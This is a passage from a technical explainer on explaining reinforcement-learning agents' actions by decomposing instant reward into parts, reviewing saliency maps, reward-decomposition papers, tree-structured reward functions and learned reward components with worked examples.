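# Explaining reinforcement learning decisions by assigning instant reward to regions of the observation

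## What does it mean to explain an action by the reward in view?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents choose their actions with a deep neural network, and nobody can tell why an agent made a particular decision by reading the numbers inside its network. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for these reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

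One way to explain an agent's action is to divide the reward it receives at a single step among the parts of what it currently sees, and present the parts with the largest shares as the reason for the action. If a game character runs to the right, and a coin on the right accounts for the points it has just earned, then the coin is the explanation. This seemingly obvious approach rests on several assumptions, and stating them requires some vocabulary.

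### The agent's loop

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied a game small enough to follow by hand. An agent has to walk across a grid to a goal block. At each time step, it receives a greyscale picture of 11 by 11 pixels and makes a move, and the environment returns a reward of 1 if the move brought the agent onto the goal block and 0 if not.

The picture is the observation, the input the agent receives at one time step. A region is a part of one observation: a single pixel in this game, a patch of pixels or a whole object in a richer one. The instant reward is the number the environment returns at a single step. In Atari games, a common test bed for this research, it is usually based on the score. For example, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) used the rescaled change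 in score since the last step.

Researchers call the full situation the state, and the part of it that the agent receives the observation. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so an agent that has to return the ball also needs earlier frames or a memory. In the grid game, the difference between state and observation hardly matters.

The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. Training does not look for the policy that earns the most at each single step. It looks for the one with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from a step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

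Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

In this formula, rₜ is the instant reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent, three moves from the goal, walks straight to it, which ends the game.

| Step | Moves left | Instant reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 |
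| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with a discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to distant rewards. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) used a factor of 0.99 for its game-playing agents, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

The last term is the action value, or Q-value. It is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

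Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The E denotes an average over the game's randomness. At the first step of the example, a move towards the goal has an action value of 0.81. A move away from it adds two extra moves, so the reward arrives only with the fifth move and the action value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An agent that picks the move with the highest action value therefore moves towards the goal. The instant reward is 0 for both moves, so it can't be used to choose between them. This problem grows with the length of the task.

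### What a saliency map shows

Explanations that point at regions of a picture usually take the form of a saliency map, an image that marks how strongly each part of the input affects a chosen output of a model. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the technique to research on image classifiers. For a classifier, the output of interest is the label.

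One way to draw such a map is to damage the image a little at a time. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small spot of the game frame, ran the agent's network on the blurred frame, and measured how far the output had moved:

S(i) = ½ ‖f(o) − f(oᵢ)‖²

Here o is the observation, oᵢ is the same observation with the area around spot i blurred, and f is the output under study. They repeated this for spots about five pixels apart and coloured the frame according to the result. Other methods use gradients or special propagation rules instead of blurring, but someone must still choose f first.

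For an agent, the choice of f changes what the map shows. If f is the set of scores from which the policy picks an action, the map marks the regions that affect the choice of action. If f is the action value or the state value (the expected return from a state under the policy), the map marks the regions that affect the agent's forecast of future reward. Michaud and colleagues applied the same blurring method to a network that predicts the instant reward. The resulting reward map marks the regions that affect the predicted reward for the current step alone.

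Policy and value maps of the same frame can differ considerably. In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues saw the policy map highlight the alien the agent was about to aim at, while the value map still highlighted one it had just shot. The value map shifted to the new target later, shortly before the agent scored. Across training, too, the regions most important to the policy were generally very different from those most important to the value.

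Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, measured the difference between value and policy maps in Starpilot, a space shooter. They computed gradients for both outputs and masked every pixel below a fixed threshold. The value maps covered large parts of the scene at every image resolution, which they had expected because a value assesses the whole situation. In the policy maps of one network design, the masked share rose from about 72 per cent to 82 per cent as the image grew from 64 to 112 pixels a side, leaving mainly the ship, nearby enemies and projectiles visible. The policy maps of a second design remained diffuse, so the contrast between value and policy maps also depends on the network.

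A heat map over a game frame means little unless the reader knows which of the agent's outputs it explains. Huber and colleagues complain that researchers often ignore this, and they found that a saliency method's performance differs considerably between state values and action values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) divides the output more finely, with a separate map for the expected return from each type of reward in a strategy game. For maps made by disturbing the image, Saulières lists four outputs in use, none of which is the instant reward: the policy, the state value, the action value and the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average.

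### The recipe

The explanation by instant reward, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, describe in a single sentence on related work, comes down to two steps. First, write the instant reward as a sum of contributions, one for each of the n regions of the current observation oₜ:

rₜ = c₁(oₜ) + c₂(oₜ) + … + cₙ(oₜ)

The method then selects the regions whose contribution passes a threshold, or the k regions with the largest contributions, and shows them to the user as the reason for the action.

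Researchers have already built both steps into working systems for other purposes. *Zero-shot Policy Learning with Spatial Temporal Reward Decomposition on Contingency-aware Observation* (2019) uses such a sum to transfer skills to unfamiliar environments. The method divides the agent's surroundings into sub-regions, and a network scores each one. Training fits the scores, summed over regions and combined over time, to the reward at the end of the episode. For the selection step, *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps only the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest, but it ranks them by the gradient of the action value, not the instant reward.

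In the grid game, the choice between a threshold and a top-k rule determines which regions the user sees. At the first step the reward is 0. If every contribution is 0 as well, a positive threshold selects no regions, and the user learns that the recipe has no explanation for that step. A top-k rule still returns k regions, but the selection is arbitrary because all contributions are tied. Both rules also favour high contributions over negative ones, so they omit a region that brings a penalty unless the designer ranks contributions by absolute size, even though a penalty can be a very good reason to move.

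In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) make a strong case for using reward to explain an agent's actions. Most saliency methods for agents look for the features that account for the action. They argue that this approach suits a classifier, because a classifier is trained to match its outputs to given labels. An agent is not given the right actions to match, but is rewarded for results, and its actions are only the means to them.

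The paper gives two examples. In the first, a car can avoid an oncoming vehicle by steering left by 0.12 or 0.15. The behaviour is the same either way, but a method that has to reproduce the exact number may mark details that affect only the third decimal of the steering. In the second, two agents see the same falling balls and both move right. One is supposed to catch balls and moves towards the middle one, while the other is supposed to avoid them and moves away from the left one. An explanation based only on the action marks the same features for both agents, although the reward distinguishes them.

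Michaud and colleagues add that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that serves it. A passenger going to the airport in a strange city cannot predict the driver's next turn but knows where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable, which would make rewards easier to study than policies. These are good arguments for looking at reward, but weaker ones for looking at the reward of one step, because an agent learns to maximise the return, and Yang and colleagues themselves extended their method to rewards over several steps.

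### What the recipe takes for granted

Writing the reward as a sum over regions assumes that the reward depends on what is visible in the current observation. This is only roughly true even in the grid game, where the reward depends on two successive observations. The environment's code checks where the goal was before the move and whether the agent covers it afterwards. When Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward, it instead learned to predict 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in ordinary play because an agent that reaches the goal hides it. But when the researchers deleted the goal block from the picture, the network predicted a reward close to 1 where the true reward was 0. Because the network's prediction depends on the absence of a goal block, it is hard to say which region should get the credit.

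The sum also assumes that the reward can be divided. Suppose the agent steps onto the goal and earns 1. Erasing either the agent or the goal from the scene would reduce the reward to 0, so each is worth 1 when measured by removal, and the two values add up to 2 for a reward of 1. There are respectable conventions for giving each a half, but the half comes from the convention and corresponds to nothing in the game. The problem is general. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, splits such a score exactly into additive parts from inside the network, and its documentation includes a warning that a part's contribution and the effect of removing it are different quantities.

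The selection step makes the boldest assumption, that a high contribution is a reason for acting. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the reward map that Michaud and colleagues computed most consistently marked the score display, because the displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward and a network can predict the reward from that change alone. In Breakout, where the display lags one step behind, the map marked the ball. The Seaquest map may well show correctly what the reward predictor relied on, but it would be an absurd explanation of why a player fired a torpedo. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes the habit behind such readings, in which people look at a saliency pattern together with the agent's behaviour and infer what the agent must have had in mind.

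There is a more basic reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on neural networks. If every state s is given a number Φ(s), adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step leaves the best policy unchanged. Michaud and colleagues cite this known result as a limit on their own method. In the grid game, suppose Φ is minus the number of moves left to the goal. The first step, from three moves away to two, then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 instead of 0. A reward map of that step could be blank under the original reward, but under the altered one it would assign a total of 1.2, most naturally to the agent and the goal, even though the best move is the same.

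## Which published methods fit this description?

In the StateMask sentence behind the recipe, Cheng and colleagues write of "decomposing the agent's instant reward to regions in its current observation". They cite four papers for it:

- Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*
- Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*
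- Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*
- Bewley and Lecue (2022), *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*

None of the four methods fits the description. Three show long-run value instead of instant reward, and only one marks regions of an image.

### An earlier wording

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), published two years before StateMask, describes the same line of work differently. According to EDGE, reward decomposition re-engineers an agent's reward function so that the reward at each time step means more to a person, who can then use the "instant reward gain" to interpret the action. Its examples are Juozapaitis and colleagues; Lin, Lam and Fern; and a 2017 paper by Shu, Xiong and Socher on learning skills across several tasks. Three of EDGE's four authors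 also worked on StateMask, which omits the 2017 paper from its list and adds Bewley and Lecue, and Lin, Zhao and colleagues.

The EDGE and StateMask wordings set different requirements. Suppose a driving agent receives a reward of −3 at some step. A method meets the EDGE wording if the designer built the reward from named parts, so that the user sees −1 for fuel and −2 for leaving the lane, even though neither part is a region of the camera image. To meet the StateMask wording, the method would have to divide the −3 among the truck ahead, the lane marking and the rest of the image.

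The regions probably come from how both papers group earlier research. Both are about finding the time steps that decide a game's final reward, and both contrast this with methods that explain a single action. Guo and colleagues describe all these methods, including reward decomposition, as pinpointing the features of an observation that are critical for an action. This is a fair summary of saliency maps but a poor one of reward decomposition. The StateMask sentence seems to apply that summary to reward decomposition specifically.

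The EDGE wording is closer to the papers, though it also refers to the instant reward. The table compares each of the four papers with the description.

| Paper | What the method splits | Into what | Instant reward or long-run value | Region of the observation marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | The reward, and with it the action value | Types of reward named by the designer | Long-run value | No |
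| Lin, Zhao and colleagues | The reward, and with it the action value | Channels that the network learns | Long-run value | Yes, in saliency maps of the channels' action values |
| Lin, Lam and Fern | The difference between the values of two actions | Contributions of predicted future events | Long-run value | No |
| Bewley and Lecue | The estimated quality of a whole run | Leaves of a tree, each with a fixed reward per step | Instant reward | No, a leaf is a part of the space of states and actions |

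The method of Juozapaitis and colleagues fits this description only in that it splits the reward. The split is by type of reward, not by region of the observation, and the user sees the agent's expected future reward of each type.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues use a network that splits the reward into channels, not into regions of the observation. A saliency method then marks the pixels that affect each channel's action value, which produces pictures like those the StateMask sentence suggests. A bright patch therefore marks pixels that affect the predicted future reward, but the instant reward at that step may well be 0.

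Lin, Lam and Fern's method fits the description least. A designer supplies features that a person can understand, such as energy use or a change in altitude. The agent predicts the future total of each feature after each action and computes its action values from these predictions. The explanation lists the predicted totals that make one action better than another. Setting the discount factor for the features to 0 would reduce each prediction to the feature's present value. Lin, Lam and Fern describe this as the traditional use of features and choose a factor above 0 to go beyond it. Even at 0, the network would combine the features into an estimate of long-run return.

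Some of Lin, Lam and Fern's features do refer to regions. In a game where a cart balances a pole, one feature counts how long the cart will stay in a safe part of the track. Such a region is a range of values of one variable, and the method does not highlight it in an image. Lin, Lam and Fern argue against explaining agents through highlighted images because users have to interpret them subjectively and saliency methods lack "a clear semantics". They set out to replace the kind of explanation that the StateMask sentence attributes to them.

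Two works outside the list of four are closer to the description than most of the works on the list. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, which Cheng and colleagues cite among the papers on saliency maps, uses a separate saliency map for each type of reward. Michaud and colleagues made reward maps that come close to the first step of the recipe, but they used the maps to check what a reward function had learned and did not present the brightest pixels as an agent's reason for acting.

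### Rewards in the form of a tree

Of the four, only Bewley and Lecue work with the instant reward itself. They study preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a person compares pairs of runs and indicates which is better, a program infers a reward function from the answers, and the agent trains on that function. Earlier methods stored the function in a neural network, so a person could not read it to check whether it rewarded the right behaviour. Bewley and Lecue store it in a tree of yes-or-no tests instead.

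Each test checks one number against a threshold, for example whether the distance to the goal is at least 5.84. The numbers describe the state or the action, and the agent receives them directly, without an image. Each result determines the next test until a leaf is reached, which holds the reward for that step. Each leaf therefore covers a box-shaped region of the space of states and actions.

The algorithm builds the tree from human preferences as follows.

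1. The person watches two runs i and j side by side and rates them on a scale from 0 to 10. The algorithm converts the rating into a probability yᵢⱼ, between 0.1 and 0.9, that run i is the better one.
2. It gives every run a score μ, called its fitness, so that the differences between scores match the ratings as closely as possible: μᵢ − μⱼ ≈ Φ⁻¹(yᵢⱼ). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a probability of 0.5 into a difference of 0 and a probability near 1 into a large positive difference.
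3. It spreads each run's score evenly over the run's T steps, because the person never said which steps made the run good.
4. It sets the reward of a leaf x to the average share of all steps that fall into the leaf. If Nₓᵢ is the number of steps that run i spends there, then

rₓ = Σᵢ Nₓᵢ (μᵢ / T) / Σᵢ Nₓᵢ

5. It grows the tree one split at a time, always choosing the leaf, variable and threshold that most reduce the squared differences between the steps' shares and the rewards of their leaves. After reaching a maximum size (100 leaves in the experiments), it undoes the splits one by one and keeps the size with the best balance between matching the ratings and staying small.

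FoodLava, one of the test environments, is a maze 10 units wide and 10 high. There is lava where the horizontal position x is at most 3, and food where x and the vertical position y are both at least 8. Suppose a person compares two runs of four steps and gives run A the strongest possible preference over run B. The algorithm treats this as a probability of 0.9, so the two runs' scores differ by Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28. If the scores are centred on 0, A gets 0.64 and B gets −0.64, which is 0.16 and −0.16 per step.

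Run A spends one step in the lava, one in the middle and two at the top of the maze, where it reaches the food only with the last step. Run B spends three steps in the lava and one in the middle. A tree with two tests gives three leaves:

| Leaf | Steps of run A | Steps of run B | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| y at least 8 | 2 | 0 | (0.16 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.16 |
| y below 8, x at least 3 | 1 | 1 | (0.16 − 0.16) / 2 = 0 |
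| y below 8, x below 3 | 1 | 3 | (0.16 − 3 × 0.16) / 4 = −0.08 |

These rewards add up to 0.24 over the steps of run A and −0.24 over those of run B, so the tree ranks the runs as the person did. But an agent earns 0.16 anywhere along the top of the maze, so the tree gives it no reason to go on to the food.

The example shows why a leaf differs from a region of the observation. At each step the agent is in exactly one leaf, and the whole instant reward comes from that leaf, so a single observation has no shares of reward to rank, and a rule that picks the top k parts would have only one part to pick. The sum over leaves describes a whole run. It is calculated by multiplying each leaf's reward by the number of steps spent there and adding the results.

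In FoodLava, the state is the agent's position, so Bewley and Lecue can draw the leaves as coloured rectangles on top of the maze. Each rectangle marks the positions in which the agent would receive a certain reward, not the parts of the current picture on which that reward depends. This difference is easy to miss because the drawing looks very much like a reward map. In RoboCar, where the agent drives a car around obstacles to a goal, the leaves depend on quantities such as the distance and bearing to the goal, so a leaf no longer corresponds to a patch of ground.

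The trees also explain the reward function but not the choice of action. In the experiments with human ratings, no tree contained a test on the action, so every learned reward depended only on the state. All actions available in a given state then earn the same instant reward, as at the first step of the grid game, so that reward cannot determine which one to choose.

### What the trees achieved

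Bewley and Lecue tested the algorithm in FoodLava and RoboCar and in two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Each experiment used 600 to 620 comparisons, which they equate to about an hour of human time. Their baselines were agents trained on the original, hand-written rewards, and they measured success by those same rewards.

In the easiest setting, a program supplied the preferences using the original reward function. Agents trained on the resulting trees performed as well as the comparison agents in the pendulum task and RoboCar, and slightly worse in the other two tasks. The FoodLava tree needed nine leaves. These results show that a small tree can recover a known reward function from comparisons, but the program always preferred the better run.

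Then 62 people rated pairs of recorded runs. In the pendulum and landing tasks, the agents did only slightly worse than with the simulated judge. In FoodLava, the tree had the same flaw as the small example. One leaf with a large positive reward covered the entire upper third of the maze, and the agent solved most of the maze but did not go on to the food. Most recorded runs that reached the upper third had also reached the food, and a method that spreads credit evenly over a run cannot separate the effects of the two on the ratings.

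The failure in RoboCar was more instructive, because Bewley and Lecue could trace it to the recorded runs. The tree correctly gave the highest reward near the goal, but further away it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal and penalised it for leaving a narrow corridor. It penalised leaving the corridor because the car always starts facing right, so most successful runs had driven straight ahead and stayed inside. It rewarded facing away because successful cars had often turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones had driven straight at the goal and got stuck. With a neural network in place of the tree, Bewley and Lecue would have seen that the agent sometimes ignored the goal, but would have found it much harder to work out why.

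They also used the tree to compare episodes, writing short report cards that list the leaves an agent visited and the reward it collected there. Two late RoboCar episodes ranked in the top tenth by learned reward. In one, the car reached the goal, and in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. This is a good use of instant reward as an explanation, but it covers a whole episode and is meant for developers checking the reward function.

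In a further experiment, one of the two authors rated runs while the agent was still learning. When the reward was fixed after 100 episodes, performance rose and then fell. The landing agent, for example, had learned from a tree that rewarded closeness to the ground at any speed, and it crashed. Spreading the same number of ratings over 190 episodes produced a tree that penalised fast descent, and the landings became softer. This is weak evidence about how other people would fare, because the experiment had only one participant, who knew the algorithm well.

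Bewley and Lecue regarded their trees as distinct from the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues. They suggested that future work could add a layer of interpretability by combining the trees with agents that learn decomposed value functions.

### Where surveys put reward decomposition

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning have no standard category for these methods. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has separate branches for the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. A different survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has three branches: the immediate context of single actions, influential training experiences together with the formal model of the task, and long-term behaviour. Methods that restructure the reward function fit most naturally in the second branch, because the reward function is part of the formal model of the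 task.

Three of the StateMask authors have since published a survey themselves. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four levels of explanation:

- feature-level methods, which find the important parts of an observation
- state-level methods, which find the critical steps of a run
- dataset-level methods, which find the most influential training data
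- model-level methods, which make the policy itself readable

The feature-level methods they discuss disturb the input, compute gradients or use attention (a network component that weights parts of the input). They do not discuss reward decomposition, and their reference list contains none of the four papers that the StateMask sentence cites. They give no reason for the omission, so we can't assume it is a correction.

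*SPOTting the Future* (2026), a paper on forward-looking explanations, adopts the same four-level scheme but widens the last level to include methods that analyse a model of the environment. The agents of Lin, Lam and Fern would fit at the model level in either version, because they compute action values from readable predictions. StateMask instead groups them with methods that search an observation for important regions.

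Saulières sorts the literature by what a method explains, and counts 176 works on an agent's policy, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. The methods of Juozapaitis et al. and of Lin, Lam and Fern belong in the single-action group, since they explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Bewley and Lecue's trees are harder to place because they explain a reward function, which is not a policy, an action or a sequence of actions.

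## How can one reward number be split into parts?

The environment returns a single number at each step, and a method that splits it has to decide how much each part receives. The parts, called reward components, must add up to the original reward:

r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Requiring n components to sum to the reward r gives one equation with n unknowns, so we can choose the first n − 1 components freely and let the last one make up the difference. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, give two splits that satisfy the equation but are useless because they add no information to the undivided reward. One gives every component r/n, and the other gives the whole reward to one component and 0 to the rest.

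Other valid splits are misleading. In Monster-Treasure, a small grid game from *RD2* by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), the agent earns 2 for reaching a treasure chest and loses 2 for hitting a wandering monster. Anyone who knows the rules would split the reward into a treasure component and a monster component. But suppose someone moves 3 from the treasure component to the monster component at every step. In the table, the treasure component always comes first.

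| Event | Reward | Split by event | Equal shares | Split by event, with 3 moved across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −1 and 3 |
| Monster | −2 | 0 and −2 | −1 and −1 | −3 and 1 |
| Both at once | 0 | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 | −1 and 1 |

All three splits add up to the correct reward. But if we explain each reward by its largest component, the last split would always give the monster as the reason, even when the agent has just found the treasure. Choosing a split therefore requires another criterion, which determines what the user sees.

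### Rules written by a designer

The simplest solution is for a person who knows the game to write down the split. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for six Atari games in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*. In Pong, the reward of −1 for losing a point becomes [−1, 0], and the reward of +1 for winning a point becomes [0, 1]. In AirRaid, where different targets are worth 100, 75, 50 or 25, each amount has its own component.

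Other games need some arithmetic because several events can pay in the same step. In the driving game UpNDown, the agent gets 10 for staying alive, 100 for reaching a flag and 400 for destroying an enemy car. The rule for a reward r is:

1. If r − 10 is a multiple of 100, set r₁ = 10. Otherwise set r₁ = 0.
2. If r − r₁ − 100 is a multiple of 200, set r₂ = 100. Otherwise set r₂ = 0.
3. Put the rest into r₃.

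The rule correctly splits a reward of 510 into 10, 100 and 400. But it uses only the reward and not the screen, so it works only when the reward identifies the events. In Gopher, the agent gets 20 for filling a hole and 80 for catching a gopher. The first component receives 20 if r − 20 is a multiple of 100, and the second receives the rest. If both events happened in the same step, the reward would be 100, and the rule would assign all of it to the second component because 80 is not a multiple of 100.

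In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) reuse the same six games and write that the games' rewards "admit a fixed decomposition". Both papers use the components to test learning algorithms, where a rough split does little harm. The fixed splits explain very little, though. In Pong, the two components show whether the agent won or lost the point, which is already clear from the sign of the reward.

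A designer who can read the reward function's code can split the reward better, because the code often already contains separate terms. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that explains agents with large language models, gives a model the Python code of the reward function and prompts it to write a new version that returns a tuple of components, along with a short name for each. Explanations that use named reward types, such as those of Juozapaitis and colleagues, depend on this kind of split.

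Other recent work also starts from parts that someone has defined. In *SLAC* (2025), a method for training robots, the designer supplies the reward terms, such as one for reaching a location and one for avoiding collisions. The method learns from data only which of the robot's actions affect which term. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha, 2026) trains language-model agents and divides the reward for a whole run, rather than for one step, among a fixed list of subtasks.

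### Components that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh looked for a criterion that requires no knowledge of the game. They think of each component of the reward as a resource that the agent can gather. In a good split, an agent that tries to gather one resource succeeds without gathering the others.

A neural network reads the state s and outputs a number Fᵢ(s) for each component. A softmax function converts these numbers into shares of the environment's reward R(s):

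Rᵢ(s) = R(s) · exp(Fᵢ(s)) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ(s))

With two components and outputs of 2 and 0, the shares are about 88 and 12 per cent. The shares are always positive and add up to 1, so the components add up to the reward exactly. However, no component can have the opposite sign to the reward, and when the reward is 0, every component is 0. If the agent in Monster-Treasure found the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the formula would give the same components as for a step in which nothing happened.

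To choose among the possible shares, Grimm and Singh train a separate policy for each component. Let Uᵢⱼ be the expected return in component i when the agent follows the best policy for component j. The objective adds up what each policy collects of its own component and subtracts what it collects of the others, averaged over starting states:

J = E[Σᵢ Uᵢᵢ − Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢⱼ]

Suppose the agent stands between two places, A and B. Each pays 1, and the game ends when the agent reaches either. Without discounting, the candidate splits score as follows:

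| Split | Collected of own component | Collected of the other component | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to the first component, B to the second | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Equal shares | ½ + ½ | ½ + ½ | 0 |
| Everything to the first component | 1 + 0 | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 |

The last row shows a range because the second policy has no reward of its own to gain, so it may or may not wander to a place that gives reward. The split by place gives the best result in either case.

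The method alternates between training the policies and adjusting the split. The agent plays and stores its experience, and each component's policy learns from it using that component's share of the reward. The program then resets the game to stored states, runs every policy for 10 steps from each one, and adjusts the shares to raise J. This last stage needs an environment that can restart from any chosen state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a robot in a kitchen.

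Grimm and Singh first tried the method on a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner. When the agent reaches a corner, it jumps to a random square and continues. With two components, the method divided the corners between two halves of the grid. With three, it grouped the two top corners and gave each bottom corner its own component. With four, every corner had its own component. The environment and rewards never changed, so the designer's choice of how many components to use determined whether a user would see the two top corners as one source of reward or two. The grid is also symmetrical, so the game itself gives no reason to group the top corners rather than the bottom ones.

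The training was also unstable. In one run, all four corners ended up in a single component, and in another, three did. A component that becomes 0 everywhere early in training gives its policy nothing to learn from, so the component can stay at 0. Grimm and Singh reduced the problem by giving more weight in the objective to the component whose policy collects the least of its own reward. They also trained four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one with the highest J, a sensible choice because the failed runs had scored visibly lower.

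They then applied the method to the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, using two to eight components. To interpret the components, they ran a random policy for 100,000 steps and plotted the position of the player's character (or its laser, in Assault) whenever a reward arrived. Different components mostly corresponded to different parts of the screen, most clearly when there were few components. Like Bewley and Lecue's coloured rectangles, these plots show where the player was when it earned the reward, not which pixels accounted for it.

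The method hardly ever divided a single reward between components. Grimm and Singh measured this with a score that is 0 when all components have equal shares and 1 when one component receives everything. Average scores ranged from 0.940 to 0.995. Even at the lowest average, in Seaquest with five components, the largest component received about 95 per cent of the reward on average. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the best split under their objective never divides a reward. The method therefore learns to sort rewarding events into groups. It can show which group the event at a given step belongs to, but not how much each of two causes contributed to the same reward.

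### Components recovered from predicted returns

Lin, Zhao and colleagues, whose saliency maps came up in the previous section, wanted a method that works without resets. They built it on distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent predicts how likely each possible return is, and not only the average. Their network has several channels, and each channel predicts the distribution of its own sub-return, Zᵢ. An operation called convolution combines two of these into the distribution of the total:

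P(Z₁ + Z₂ = v) = Σₖ P(Z₁ = aₖ) · P(Z₂ = v − aₖ)

The aₖ are the possible values of the first sub-return. If each channel's sub-return is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the total is 0 with probability ¼, 1 with probability ½ and 2 with probability ¼.

The formula treats the sub-returns as independent. Lin, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is usually wrong, but they kept it because it performed much better than a version that modelled the dependence. Zhang and colleagues later trained an agent to jointly predict the returns from both reward sources in Gopher, and the predicted returns were positively correlated. They attribute this to the agent having to fill holes to catch the gopher.

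The environment supplies only the total reward, so the main training signal applies only to the total return. It cannot prevent the channels from settling on equal shares or on all and nothing. Lin, Zhao and colleagues therefore added a disentanglement term for each pair of channels:

Jᵢⱼ = D(F(s, aᵢ) ‖ F(s, aⱼ))

In this formula, aᵢ is the action that channel i prefers, F(s, a) is the predicted distribution of the total return after action a, and D measures how much two distributions differ. Training raises this term, with a weight of 0.0001, so that the channels prefer actions with different consequences.

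The agent never needs to know the sub-rewards themselves. Lin, Zhao and colleagues calculate them afterwards, for display, by subtracting the discounted sub-return of the next step from the current one:

Rᵢ = Zᵢ − γZᵢ′

Zᵢ′ is the sub-return from the next step onwards. Lin, Zhao and colleagues themselves call the resulting sub-rewards arbitrary, and a small calculation shows how arbitrary they can be. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the instant reward is 0. Channel 1 predicts an average sub-return of 1.8 now and 2 at the next step, and channel 2 predicts 0.9 and then 1. Both sub-rewards are 0, as they should be. Now add 1 to channel 1's prediction for the current state, whatever the action, and subtract 1 from channel 2's:

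| | Before the shift: now, next | Sub-reward | After the shift: now, next | Sub-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1.8, 2 | 0 | 2.8, 2 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 0.9, 1 | 0 | −0.1, 1 | −1 |
| Total | 2.7, 3 | 0 | 2.7, 3 | 0 |

The main training signal does not change because the total is the same, and the disentanglement term does not change because each channel's best action is the same. But the display now shows a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 at a step where nothing happened. The function Φ in the grid game allowed the same kind of shift, except that here the two channels' changes cancel. In practice, the network's structure and the limited range of values it can predict restrict such shifts, but the training objective does not rule them out.

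Lin, Zhao and colleagues compared their agent with Rainbow, a leading Atari agent at the time, on six games with three random seeds each, and report that their agent performed significantly better. Three channels did better than two in more complicated games such as Seaquest and UpNDown, but not in simpler ones such as Gopher and Asterix.

They looked at the channels most closely in Seaquest, where a submarine earns points by shooting sharks and rescuing divers. The first channel's sub-reward dominated near the surface, where the submarine brings up divers and refills its oxygen. The second channel's dominated when the submarine shot sharks. When each channel controlled the submarine alone, the first stayed close to the surface, while the second hunted aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. This is good evidence that the two channels had learned different strategies. The evidence for the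 sub-rewards is weaker, because it comes from single trajectories in one game, and the sub-rewards only roughly added up to the true reward.

The saliency map of the first channel's action values highlighted the oxygen, and the second channel's map highlighted the sharks and the places where sharks are likely to appear. Empty water can't account for points the submarine has just earned, but it affects the action values because a shark may soon come out of it.

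The reviewer who summarized the discussion of the paper for NeurIPS (2019) acknowledged a clear improvement but asked how the six games had been selected and whether there had been "an unconscious bias". The selection also matters for explanations, because Lin, Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose games with several sources of reward, where a meaningful split exists. Their results don't show what two channels would learn in a game with only one source, and a user who didn't know the game couldn't tell whether the channels meant anything.

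### Components that depend on few features

Both of these learned methods use long-run values to split the instant reward. Grimm and Singh compare the returns that different policies collect, and Lin, Zhao and colleagues derive the sub-rewards from predicted returns. The split of a single step's reward therefore depends on what the agent can reach later.

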